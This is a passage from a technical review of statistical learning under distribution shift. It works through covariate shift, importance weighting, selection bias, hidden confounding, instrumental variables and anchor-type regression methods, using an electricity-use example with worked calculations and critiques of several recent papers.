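In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) ask instead why ERM so often does well on its own. They argue that a larger shift between the training environments brings ERM closer to the invariant predictor. Their main example is again the chain X₁ → Y → X₂. If the noise in Y has variance b and the noise in X₂ has variance c, least squares gives X₂ a weight of b/(b + c), which approaches zero as c grows. In their simulations, they set b = 1 and let c take the values 1 to 3 in three environments, or 1 to 30 in thirty. With c averaged over the pooled data, the same formula gives X₂ a weight of 0.33 for three environments and 0.06 for thirty.

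The algebra is right, but the improvement comes from the amount of noise in X₂, not from the shift. If c were 30 in every environment, the weight would be 0.03 with no shift in c. When the noise in Y varies instead, as in the regression benchmark, a larger shift can make ERM worse. In the one-dimensional anti-causal example, raising σₑ in the noisier environment from 2 to 10 increases ERM's weight on X₂ from 0.67 to 0.98.

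Zheng and Teng also state that the ERM solution is an invariant predictor if the causal relation between X and Y is linear and no confounder or other variable interferes with it. This can't be true if effects of Y are among the covariates, since the ERM solution in their own example gives X₂ a positive weight for any finite c. Without such effects, the claim is close to the familiar result for covariate shift. Their more general bounds are harder to accept because they are supposed to hold for any estimator, including one that ignores the data.

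## Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, towns have different mixes of homes, but a given kind of home uses the same amount of electricity on average in every town. The invariant predictor can therefore use all the covariates, which makes this the mildest of the four settings. A model can still fail if it is too simple or if it is applied to homes unlike any in the training data.

### The strict and the weak version

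The strict definition requires the whole distribution Pₑ(Y | X = x) to be the same in every environment e, for every x. The weak version requires this only of the expected value, Eₑ[Y | X = x], and the benchmark of Ahuja and colleagues meets only this version. Their theorem on covariate shift also assumes that the covariates have the same support (the set of values they can take) in every environment.

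Whether the difference matters depends on what the model is for. Write m(x) for the shared expected value of Y. The risk of a predictor f under squared error is then

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[(m(X) − f(X))²] + (average variance of Y given X in environment e).

The second term does not involve f, so m is the best predictor no matter how noisy the environment is. But prediction intervals do depend on the noise. In the one-dimensional example, the noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first environment and 2 in the second, so an interval of ±0.39 around the prediction contains 95% of outcomes in the first and only about 16% in the second. A planner who has to guarantee enough capacity for peak use needs the strict version, or at least a separate estimate of the noise in each town.

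### One target for ERM and IRM

In the one-dimensional example, X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, so each least-squares coefficient is the covariate's covariance with Y divided by its own variance. The coefficients are

(2σₑ²/2σₑ², 0/1) = (1, 0),

whatever the value of σₑ, so pooling the environments changes nothing.

IRM has the same target. The predictor X₁ has the lowest risk in each environment, and its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is zero. X₁ therefore minimizes both parts of the objective for any penalty weight λ. V-REx and group DRO also select X₁. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ in environment e is [1 + 2(1 − a)²]·σₑ² + b², so a = 1, b = 0 minimizes both the largest training risk and V-REx's combination of the average and variance of the risks.

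Methods with the same target can still differ in how precisely they estimate it from a finite sample. Pooled least squares gives each observation the same weight, although the noise variance is 100 times higher in the second environment. Dividing each squared error by the noise variance of its environment reduces the sampling variance of the coefficient of X₁ from about 0.98/n to 0.5/n, where n is the total number of observations. For X₂, whose true coefficient is zero, the variance falls from 2.02/n to 0.08/n, a factor of about 25. So if only the weak version holds, there is a good case for weighting the environments, even though plain least squares also converges to the true coefficients as n grows.

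### When ordinary fitting is enough

A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. In that case f can equal m, which makes the first term of Rₑ(f) zero in every environment, so the distribution of X does not affect which f is best. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the same argument for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood at every x, and therefore also on average over any distribution of x. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares, and so as ERM.

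This only settles the case of unlimited data. For finite samples, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) proved that, under some regularity conditions, maximum likelihood on the old data alone is minimax optimal up to a constant factor. That is, no other method has a substantially lower excess risk in the worst case, where excess risk is the gap between a model's risk on the new data and the lowest possible risk. The lower bound holds for any fixed pair of input distributions, so it applies even to methods that know both distributions exactly.

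In large samples, the excess risk is of the order of

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n,

apart from a logarithmic factor in the upper bound. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the old and the new inputs. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the parameters are after training, and I_T measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the new data. For linear regression with d covariates and noise of variance 1, suppose the old inputs are standard Gaussian and the new ones have mean α and variance s² in each direction. The trace is then ‖α‖² + s²d. With ten covariates and s = 1, moving the mean by a distance of 10 raises it from 10 to 110, so the analyst needs about eleven times as much data for the same accuracy. Covariate shift can be expensive even when ERM is the right method.

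The guarantee is weaker when there are too many covariates for the data to determine all the coefficients. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, assuming a known limit on the size of the coefficients and known covariances for the old and new inputs. It proves that the best method applies a linear transformation to an ordinary estimate from the old data, which adds some bias but reduces variance. The transformation depends on both covariance matrices, and a convex program can compute it. Information about the new inputs can therefore be useful even if the linear model is correct. The paper also gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train large models, is close to optimal without that information.

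### Importance weighting for a misspecified model

If the model is too simple to represent m, it has to make errors somewhere, and the training distribution determines where. Let p(x) be the density of the training inputs and q(x) the density of the test inputs. Under strict covariate shift, the test risk of f is

∫∫ (y − f(x))² P(y | x) q(x) dy dx = ∫∫ (y − f(x))² · [q(x)/p(x)] · P(y | x) p(x) dy dx.

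The right-hand side averages the squared errors over the training distribution, with each error multiplied by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Minimizing the weighted training error therefore minimizes the test risk. If only the weak version holds, the two sides differ by a noise term that does not depend on f, so the minimizer is still correct but the weighted error is no longer a valid estimate of the test error.

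This method is called importance weighting. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced it for covariate shift, applying the weights to the log-likelihood instead of the squared errors.

For example, suppose Y = x² exactly and the analyst fits a straight line. The training inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and the test inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. The density ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 on [1, 2] and 0 on [0, 1), so weighting discards the training points below 1.

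| Fit | Line | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 2x − 2/3 | 4/45 ≈ 0.089 | 4/45 ≈ 0.089 |
| Weighted | 3x − 13/6 | 241/180 ≈ 1.34 | 1/180 ≈ 0.006 |

With u = x − 1, the unweighted fit's error at x is x² − 2x + 2/3 = u² − 1/3. The average of its square for u between 0 and 1 is 1/5 − 2/9 + 1/9 = 4/45, which is the unweighted test error.

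Weighting reduces the test error by a factor of 16 but makes the line about 15 times worse on [0, 1], so it helps only if the analyst knows where the new inputs will be. The analyst knows this in domain adaptation but not in the OOD problem.

Misspecification can also make covariate shift look like a change in the relation between x and Y. If Y = x² on both intervals, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 on [0, 1] and a slope of 3 on [1, 2], so an analyst who compared the two regressions might conclude that the relation had changed. Adding x² as a second covariate solves both problems without weights, and a richer model is often the better remedy if there is enough data to fit it.

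### The price of weighting

Unequal weights waste data. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / E[w(X)²],

where the expectation is over the training inputs. In the example, E[w²] = ½ · 2² = 2, so the effective sample size is n/2, as one would expect after throwing away half the data.

Whether weighting lowers the test error overall depends on the noise and the sample size. Suppose Y = x² plus noise of variance v. Estimating the two coefficients adds about 2v/n to the test error of the unweighted line and about 4v/n to that of the weighted line. Weighting also reduces the systematic error by 4/45 − 1/180 = 1/12, so it lowers the total error when 2v/n is below 1/12, or n is above 24v. With a noise variance of 4, that takes roughly 100 observations. If the true relation were a straight line, there would be no systematic error to remove, and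 weighting would only double the estimation error. Shimodaira had already shown that, among weighted likelihood methods, the unweighted one is the most efficient in large samples if the model is correct. Ge and colleagues extended the comparison to all methods. They also proved that weighting is minimax optimal in certain misspecified problems, but their analysis of weighting requires an upper bound on the density ratio, which they did not need for plain maximum likelihood.

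The effective sample size shrinks quickly as the shift and the number of covariates grow. If a Gaussian covariate keeps its variance but its mean moves by one standard deviation, E[w²] is e ≈ 2.7 and the effective sample size is 37% of n. It is less than 2% of n if the mean moves by two standard deviations, and 8% if ten independent covariates of this kind each move by half a standard deviation. If a Gaussian covariate's variance at least doubles, E[w²] is infinite. This would happen to X₁ in the one-dimensional example if the planner trained on the first environment and weighted the data to resemble the second.

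None of these calculations depends on whether the shifted covariates are related to Y. If house numbers shift because the new towns have longer streets, the weights will vary with house number even though it is unrelated to electricity use. To address this, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, learn a small set of features that keep the covariates' information about the target. They then estimate the density ratio for those features alone and fit a weighted model. Their theory, which is for two-class classification, shows faster convergence than weighting on all the covariates, provided the learned features lose no relevant information. In their experiments, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

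In *C-Mixup*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to make regression less sensitive to features that vary between environments but are unrelated to the target, without reweighting examples. Their method trains on averages of pairs of examples and favours pairs with close targets, so the irrelevant features tend to average out. They proved that this works better than mixing random pairs, but only under restrictive conditions on noise and sample size.

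### When the inputs do not overlap

Weighting fails altogether if the new data contain inputs that cannot occur in training, because the density ratio is infinite at those inputs and no reweighting of the training data can show how the curve behaves there. If the example is reversed, so that the training inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and the test inputs on [0, 2], every training point has the same weight, ½, and weighting does not change the fitted line. That line is 3x − 13/6, and its test error is about 0.67, compared with 0.09 for the best possible line.

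A well-specified model can still predict well outside the training range. For example, a quadratic fitted on [1, 2] recovers Y = x² and so predicts correctly below 1. But the training data alone cannot show that the relation is still quadratic below 1, so the planner would need some other reason to believe it. Flexible models learn the relation in each region mostly from nearby data, so nothing in their design justifies extrapolating there.

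This is a practical concern in a regression benchmark from mechanics. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) turns images of handwritten digits into simulated blocks of material, each with a stiff digit in a soft background. The model predicts the change in strain energy when the block is stretched. The digit's stiffness is 100 or 90 in the training environments and 75 or 50 in the test environments. Since physics determines the energy from the stiffness pattern, P(Y given X) is the same in every environment and the strict definition of covariate shift holds. But inputs with a maximum stiffness of 50 hardly ever occur in training, so there are almost no such examples to reweight. A model can succeed only because nearly all the deformation is in the soft background, which makes the digit's exact stiffness unimportant.

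### Recent results for flexible models

Much of the recent theory concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a sum of bumps centred on the training points and uses a penalty to keep the curve smooth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that the input distribution does not affect the best fit if the model class contains the true function or is universal, meaning that it can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reviews earlier proofs that, when the class contains the true function (the well-specified case), the unweighted method with a suitable penalty is minimax optimal as long as the density ratio or its second moment is bounded. If the class is too small, the unweighted method may not converge to the best function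 in the class for the new data.

Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, analysed the weighted version for a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression. They obtained optimal rates for bounded density ratios when the model is well specified, and convergence rates for functions outside the model class. For unbounded ratios they capped the weights, which introduces a small bias but prevents a few observations from dominating the fit. Capping gives nearly optimal rates in the well-specified case. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) also caps the weights, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses estimating the ratio from data.

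In theory, then, flexible models often need no weights, but they can still do poorly without them in experiments. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports that unweighted kernel ridge regression did poorly on every standard regression dataset it was tested on, using artificially biased training samples. This is probably because a flexible model with limited data and a smoothness penalty behaves much like a model that is too simple. Also, optimal rates describe how fast errors shrink as the sample grows, and two methods with the same rate can have very different errors at a given sample size.

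For neural networks, Wang, Xing and Xu (2026), in *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift*, proved that density-ratio corrections achieve the minimax rate when the data contain several measurements per subject, whether the ratio is known or estimated. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, come closest to the planner's situation. They assume several sources of training data with the same regression function but different input distributions and noise variances, which is the weak version of covariate shift. The worst-case error shrinks at a rate governed by

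n_eff = Σⱼ nⱼ / [(1 + ρⱼ)·vⱼ],

where nⱼ is the number of observations from source j, vⱼ is its noise variance and ρⱼ measures how far its inputs are from the new ones. Two sources with 1,000 observations each, noise variances of 0.04 and 4, and no shift in the inputs would contribute 25,000 and 250. Here too, the quiet source is worth far more than pooled least squares gives it credit for.

Up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order n_eff^(−2p/(2p + K)), where p describes how smooth the regression function is and K is the largest number of inputs to any of the simpler functions that compose it. With p = 2, halving the error takes about 2.8 times the effective sample size if K = 2, but 11 times if K = 10. The optimal method divides each observation's weight by its source's noise variance and caps the density ratio. Xu and colleagues also describe a version that estimates the weights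 from one third of the data, fits networks with different caps on another third, and uses the rest to pick the best network. Like all weighting methods, it requires some information about the inputs in the new place.

### Selection bias as a boundary case

Data often reach the analyst through a selection step. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, selected) = P(y | x) · P(selected | x, y) / P(selected | x).

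If selection depends only on x, for instance because the trial favours large homes, the fraction equals 1 and the result is covariate shift. If selection also depends on y, the relation between x and y changes. Suppose Y = X₁ plus standard Gaussian noise, and the trial admits only households with Y above zero, the population average. Among the admitted households, the expected value of Y rises from 0 to 0.80 at X₁ = 0, but only from 2 to 2.06 at X₁ = 2. A regression on these data therefore underestimates the effect of floor area, and weights based on floor area cannot correct this.

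Ahuja and colleagues used selection to build a covariate-shift dataset for classification. The images are handwritten digits, labelled 1 for digits from 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest. Each image gets a random colour, coded 0 or 1, and is then kept with probability 1 − ψ if its colour matches its label and ψ if it doesn't. The value of ψ is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment, so the colour matches the label for 90% and 80% of the images in the training environments and 10% in the test environment.

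Selection here depends on the label, which would normally rule out covariate shift. The dataset qualifies only because Ahuja and colleagues take the label to be a deterministic function of the image. Selection on label and colour is then selection on the image alone. Their own formula shows how much depends on this. If an image of a high digit has the label 1 with probability r, and its colour is 0, then after selection

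P(Y = 1 | image) = rψ / [rψ + (1 − r)(1 − ψ)].

| Probability r that the label is right | ψ = 0.1 (training) | ψ = 0.2 (training) | ψ = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Ahuja and colleagues note that the probability of the label given the image is relatively stable if r is high, which seems fair when r is 99%. When r is 90%, the same image's label has even odds in one environment and is nearly certain in another, so colour becomes a spurious covariate. Many real datasets have labels that are wrong or ambiguous at least 10% of the time.

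Researchers also disagree about how to classify such data. Yuan and colleagues treat sampling bias and covariate shift as separate problems, and cite the original coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues as an example of the latter. In that dataset, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong and the colour depends on the label. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that the probability of the label 1 for a given coloured image is 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96 in the three environments, so the dataset does not meet even the weak definition of covariate shift.

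García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) point out in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* that data can reveal a change in the distribution of X, but a change in Y given X is not in general identifiable when the new data have no targets. The planner can see from a survey that a new town has larger homes, but needs meter readings from that town to find out whether homes of the same size use the same amount of electricity there.

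## Hidden confounding

Suppose the planner's survey again records the price of the family's car, X₂, instead of the electricity bill, so that household income, H, is a hidden confounder. How well each method does depends on whether income also affects floor area, X₁. The hidden confounder affects X₁ in the simulated regressions of Ahuja and colleagues, but not in their theorems.

### A confounder of Y and X₂ only

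Income would have no effect on floor area if, say, the council allocated all homes by lottery. The one-dimensional example then becomes X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + H + N_Y and X₂ = H + N₂. As before, H, N₁ and N_Y have variance σₑ² and N₂ has variance 1.

X₁ and X₂ are again uncorrelated, so the least-squares coefficients are σ²/σ² = 1 for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. At the pooled value of σ² = 2.02, ERM's coefficients are (1, 0.669). ERM estimates the effect of floor area correctly but also gives the car a nonzero coefficient, which more data will not remove.

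The invariant predictor is (1, 0), because the expected value of Y given X₁ is X₁ in every environment. IRM needs only two environments to find it here. For a predictor f = aX₁ + bX₂, half the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is

Eₑ[f(f − Y)] = (a² − a + b² − b)·σₑ² + b².

This can be zero for two different values of σₑ² only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Of these two solutions, a = 1 has the lower risk.

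| Environment | Risk of ERM | Risk of the invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training, σₑ² = 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Training, σₑ² = 4 | 4.89 | 8 |
| New, σₑ² = 4 and X₂ = −H + N₂ | 15.59 | 8 |

ERM has the lower average risk in training (2.69 against 4.04), so it is the better choice for towns like those in the training data. The last row describes a town where rich households live in the centre and own cheap cars or none. ERM predicts worse there because it relies on the car, while the invariant predictor does as well as before.

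### A confounder that also affects X₁

In most towns richer households buy larger homes, so X₁ = H + N₁. The regression of Y on X₁ alone then has the slope

Cov(X₁, Y)/Var(X₁) = 3σₑ²/2σₑ² = 1.5

in every environment, although the structural coefficient (the weight of X₁ in the equation for Y) is 1. A large home uses more electricity, and it is also a sign of a high income, which raises use further. Half the variance of X₁ comes from H, so the expected value of H given X₁ is X₁/2, and this accounts for the extra 0.5.

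Repeating the calculation for IRM gives

Eₑ[f(f − Y)] = (2a² + 2ab + b² − 3a − 2b)·σₑ² + b².

Again b must be zero, which leaves a(2a − 3) = 0. The nonzero solution gives IRM's target, (1.5, 0). Least squares gives ((σ² + 3)/(σ² + 2), σ²/(σ² + 2)), or (1.249, 0.502) on the pooled data.

This matters for the benchmark, which scores a method by the squared distance between its coefficients and a "true" vector. That vector contains the structural coefficients of X₁ and zeros for X₂, so in this example it is (1, 0). Even with unlimited data, when IRM recovers its target exactly, its squared distance from the "true" vector is 0.25, compared with 0.31 for ERM. The random weights in the ten-covariate benchmark are small, so the distance that remains with unlimited data is also small, roughly 0.02 on average. Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM's advantage in this setting disappears in larger samples,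 which they attribute to ERM's small bias. The mismatch between IRM's target and the "true" vector may also contribute.

In general the slope is 1 + Var(H)/[Var(H) + Var(N₁)], and it stays at 1.5 here only because σₑ scales both variances together. If N₁ had a variance of 1 everywhere and the variance of income (H) rose from 0.04 to 4, the slope would rise from 1.04 to 1.8, and X₁ alone would no longer give an invariant predictor.

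Whether a slope of 1.5 or 1 is better depends on what happens in the new town:

| New town | Risk with slope 1.5 | Risk with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects floor area as before | 1.5σ² | 2σ² |
| A lottery sets floor area, with variance v | 2σ² + 0.25v | 2σ² |
| All incomes are higher by t | 1.5σ² + 0.25t² | 2σ² + t² |

The structural coefficient is the safe choice if someone may set floor area from outside, because its risk then does not depend on v. It is the worse choice in the other two rows. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every strength of shift in the hidden variable.

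### Instrumental variables

If the planner does want the structural coefficient, regressing use on floor area will not give it. The classical solution is an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes the covariate for reasons unrelated to the confounder. *Generative Invariance* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2024) lists the three usual conditions: the instrument is associated with X, it is independent of the unmeasured confounders, and it has no direct effect on Y.

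For example, an old building code may have required larger homes in one of the trial towns. If its homes are 20 square metres larger on average and use 60 kWh more per month, and the towns are otherwise alike, each extra square metre adds 3 kWh per month. Income differences within a town do not matter, because the calculation uses only town averages. With more covariates, the analyst can use two-stage least squares, which first predicts the covariates from the instruments and then regresses Y on those predictions.

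The conditions are hard to meet. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, point out that if the environments serve as the instrument, they must differ only through interventions on the covariates, and there must be more environments than covariates. With ten covariates, the planner would need at least eleven towns with the same distribution of income. In the benchmark, the method fails for another reason. Every variable has a mean of zero in both environments, so the ratio of the differences is 0/0.

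### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed anchor regression as a compromise between least squares and instrumental variables. An anchor is an observed variable that none of the other variables affects, such as the town. Unlike an instrument, it may act directly on Y or on the hidden confounder. The method assumes that all variables have an overall mean of zero and chooses the coefficients b that minimize

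E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²].

Here r = Y − Xᵀb is the residual, and r_A is the part of it that a linear function of the anchors can predict. If the anchors are towns, r_A is each town's mean residual, so a large γ penalizes models whose predictions are too high on average in one town and too low in another.

To compute the estimate, the analyst splits every variable into its town average and the deviation from that average, multiplies the averages by √γ, and runs ordinary least squares on the sum of the two parts. Setting γ = 0 removes the differences between towns, which statisticians call partialling out the anchor. The method is ordinary least squares at γ = 1 and approaches two-stage least squares as γ goes to infinity.

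Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor A that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The equations are X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The residual is then (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H plus noise, and the objective becomes (3 − b)² + (1 + γ)(1 − b)² + 1. Its minimum is at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). Suppose the new environment has no anchor and shifts X by a fixed amount t instead. The expected squared errors are:

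| Method | b | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Instrumental variables recover the structural coefficient of 1, but this coefficient gives the best predictions only for large shifts. Anchor regression with γ = 5 predicts better until t reaches about 3.5.

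The main theorem is that, in a linear model, the anchor objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts go in the directions in which the anchors moved the variables in training, and γ limits their squared size relative to the training shifts. In the example, γ = 5 protects against shifts in X of up to √5 ≈ 2.24. If the anchor acted on H or Y, the protection would extend to shifts in those variables, but the method could no longer recover the causal coefficient. The method gives no protection against shifts in directions that never varied in training. To choose γ, the analyst also has to guess how much larger future shifts will be than those in training.

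Anchor regression would not help in the benchmark. The environments differ in variance but not in mean, so r_A is zero for every b and the method gives the same answer as ERM for any γ.

### Later extensions

Shen and colleagues address this gap with distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which also makes use of changes in variance. It minimizes

R_min(b) + γ·Σₑ ωₑ[Rₑ(b) − R_min(b)],

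where R_min is the smallest of the environments' risks and the weights ωₑ add up to 1. DRIG is least squares in the quietest environment at γ = 0 and pooled least squares at γ = 1. If the environments differ only in their means and one of them is an unshifted reference, it coincides with anchor regression. It protects against test noise whose second moments (the averages of its squares and products) do not exceed those in the quietest environment by more than γ times the average excess seen in training.

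In one example from the DRIG paper, the structural coefficient is 2 and the environments differ only in X. Least squares gives 2.5 in the quieter environment and 2.31 on the pooled data, while DRIG with γ = 5 gives 2.12. DRIG predicts better than the structural coefficient under small and moderate shifts, and better than least squares under strong ones. When Y and the hidden variable shift too, the structural coefficient's predictions get steadily worse as the shift grows, and DRIG predicts better than all the other methods compared.

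With the confounded floor area, however, DRIG and IRM move the coefficients in opposite directions. The risks are linear in σₑ², so DRIG with equal weights gives the least-squares solution for σ² = 0.04 + 1.98γ. Its coefficients are (1.08, 0.83) at γ = 5 and approach (1, 1) as γ grows, whereas IRM's target is (1.5, 0). The equation for the car never changed in training, so DRIG protects against larger variation in income under the same equation, which would make the car an even better predictor of income. IRM gives the car no weight because its usefulness varied. DRIG is the right choice if the new towns have more extreme incomes, and IRM is if the link between income and cars breaks, but we can't tell from the training data which will happen.

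Other extensions change the loss or the model. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, adapt the method to targets for which squared error is unsuitable, such as ordered categories or censored values (e.g. readings from a meter that stops at its maximum). They replace the squared error with the negative log-likelihood and the residual with a score residual, which measures how the log-likelihood responds to a small change in the intercept. The model then predicts a whole distribution for Y instead of a single value. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses hospital datasets as anchors and introduces anchor boosting, a non-linear version that combines decision trees. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) presents a variant for rare shifts.

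García Meixide and Ríos Insua take a different approach with generative invariance, which has no γ to choose. They write Y = βX + ε and estimate both β and the covariance K between X and ε, which measures the confounding. For a new place where the covariate has mean m and variance V, the prediction is

βx + (K/V)(x − m).

For the confounded floor area, β = 1 and K = σ². If V is still 2σ², the slope is 1.5. If outside influences add enough variation to floor area to double V, the slope falls to 1.25, and it approaches 1 as V grows. The formula adjusts the slope to the new town using only a survey of its homes.

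The method assumes that K is the same in the old and new places. The benchmark violates this assumption, because K equals σₑ², which is 0.04 in one environment and 4 in the other. If a lottery replaced the old way of allocating homes, K would fall to zero and the method would use too steep a slope. With one covariate and one training environment, the method can identify β only if the covariate has a non-zero mean and the equation for Y has no constant term, because it in effect estimates β as the average of Y divided by the average of X. With several covariates, the environments' mean vectors have to point in enough different directions, a condition the benchmark also fails because its means are zero.

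In one example, García Meixide and Ríos Insua train on data from two hospitals and predict kidney function at a third from its blood pressure readings alone, more accurately than least squares does. Their later Bayesian version (2025) adds prediction intervals. When the data barely identify β and K, its estimates depend mainly on the prior and remain stable.

### When the confounder itself shifts

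Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that looking for an invariant predictor is often the wrong aim. They consider environments that differ in the distribution of a hidden variable, U. If U affects only the cause, whether that is X or Y, the distribution of the effect given the cause stays the same, as under covariate shift or label shift. But if U affects both X and Y, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change. The joint distribution of X and Y given U is still stable, but U is unobserved.

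In their simulation, X = 0.3U + noise and Y = X − 2U + noise, and the mean of the hidden confounder U differs between environments. Within an environment, Y rises with X. Between environments, raising the mean of U by 1 raises the mean of X by 0.3 and lowers the mean of Y by 1.7, a slope of about −5.7. A regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. IRM, V-REx and group DRO gave similarly wrong results.

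Reddy and colleagues then added summaries of each environment's X values, such as the mean and quantiles, as extra covariates. The regression now recovered the correct rising trend, because the average of X in an environment is 0.3 times the average of U and so roughly indicates where U lies. Predictions improved further with a proxy, a covariate that U affects but that is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. A model given U itself did best. In a related simulation with training means of −2 and 2 and test means of 0 and 4, the error fell steadily as they added up to 20 noisy proxies. The method based on summaries needs a batch of covariates from the new environment, so the planner would have to survey a new town before making any predictions there.

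### The argument for environment-specific relations

To generalize from the simulation, Reddy and colleagues use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Ŷ be the prediction, Φ the model's features and E the environment. Their decomposition is equivalent to

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) + D − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ), with D = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ).

The first term is the information the features carry about Y within environments, and the last is the information in the features that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues claim that D is zero whenever U affects both X and Y and the covariates are either all causes or all effects of Y. A good model should then learn as much as possible about the relation between X and Y within each environment. They see this as support for models with a separately trained "expert" for each value of the confounder.

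The proof establishes this only for problems where D is zero, because one of its two inequalities implies that D is at most zero and the other that D is at least zero. A counterexample is a pair of equally common towns, one where every household is rich, has a large home and uses a lot of electricity, and one where every household is poor, has a small home and uses little. Floor area then predicts use perfectly and so provides one bit of information about it, but I(Φ; Y | E) is zero because nothing varies within a town. The advice to learn environment-specific relations may still be good, as the simulation suggests, but it does not follow from hidden confounding alone.

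### Tests on tabular data

Reddy and colleagues tested their ideas on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of classification tasks such as predicting who will be readmitted to hospital or who receives food stamps. They first estimated four kinds of shift in each dataset, found all of them significantly above zero, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But changes in the causal mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

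The estimates of concept shift, I(Y; E | X), are also implausible. They are close to 2 for seven of the eight datasets, but a target with two possible values contains at most one bit of information. The four quantities must satisfy I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X) = I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y), so the other three estimates imply a concept shift between 0.02 and 0.42. Relations between covariates and target therefore probably did change, but much less than reported.

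The main experiment compared two ERM methods, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a plain neural network, with three methods designed for distribution shift. Each method used three sets of covariates, a grouping that comes from an earlier study by Nastl and Hardt. These were the average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Old environments, all covariates | New environments, causal covariates | New, causal and arguably causal | New, all covariates |
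|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Adding the arguably causal covariates to the clearly causal ones improved every method by 2 to 7 points in new environments. Adding the rest helped only XGBoost and IRM and slightly hurt the other three methods, so the results support including arguably causal covariates more clearly than they support including all of them.

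The table averages over five random choices of training settings, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning. Reddy and colleagues therefore also tuned three of the methods on five datasets. The neural network reached 80.9% accuracy in new environments, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. IRM still seems to have trained badly. On three of the five datasets, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places for all five random seeds, as if it always predicted the more common class. On the diabetes data, its accuracy in new environments averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. These results show how hard IRM is to train, but they give little evidence of whether an invariant predictor would have done well.

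### When a proxy breaks

The car in the planner's survey is a proxy for income. Reddy and colleagues would advise the planner to include it, while IRM is designed to leave it out. The two approaches rest on different assumptions about which equation will change in the new towns. If only the distribution of income changes, the car remains a useful predictor, but if a new tax changes what people drive, including the car can make predictions worse than leaving it out, as in the town where rich households own cheap cars.

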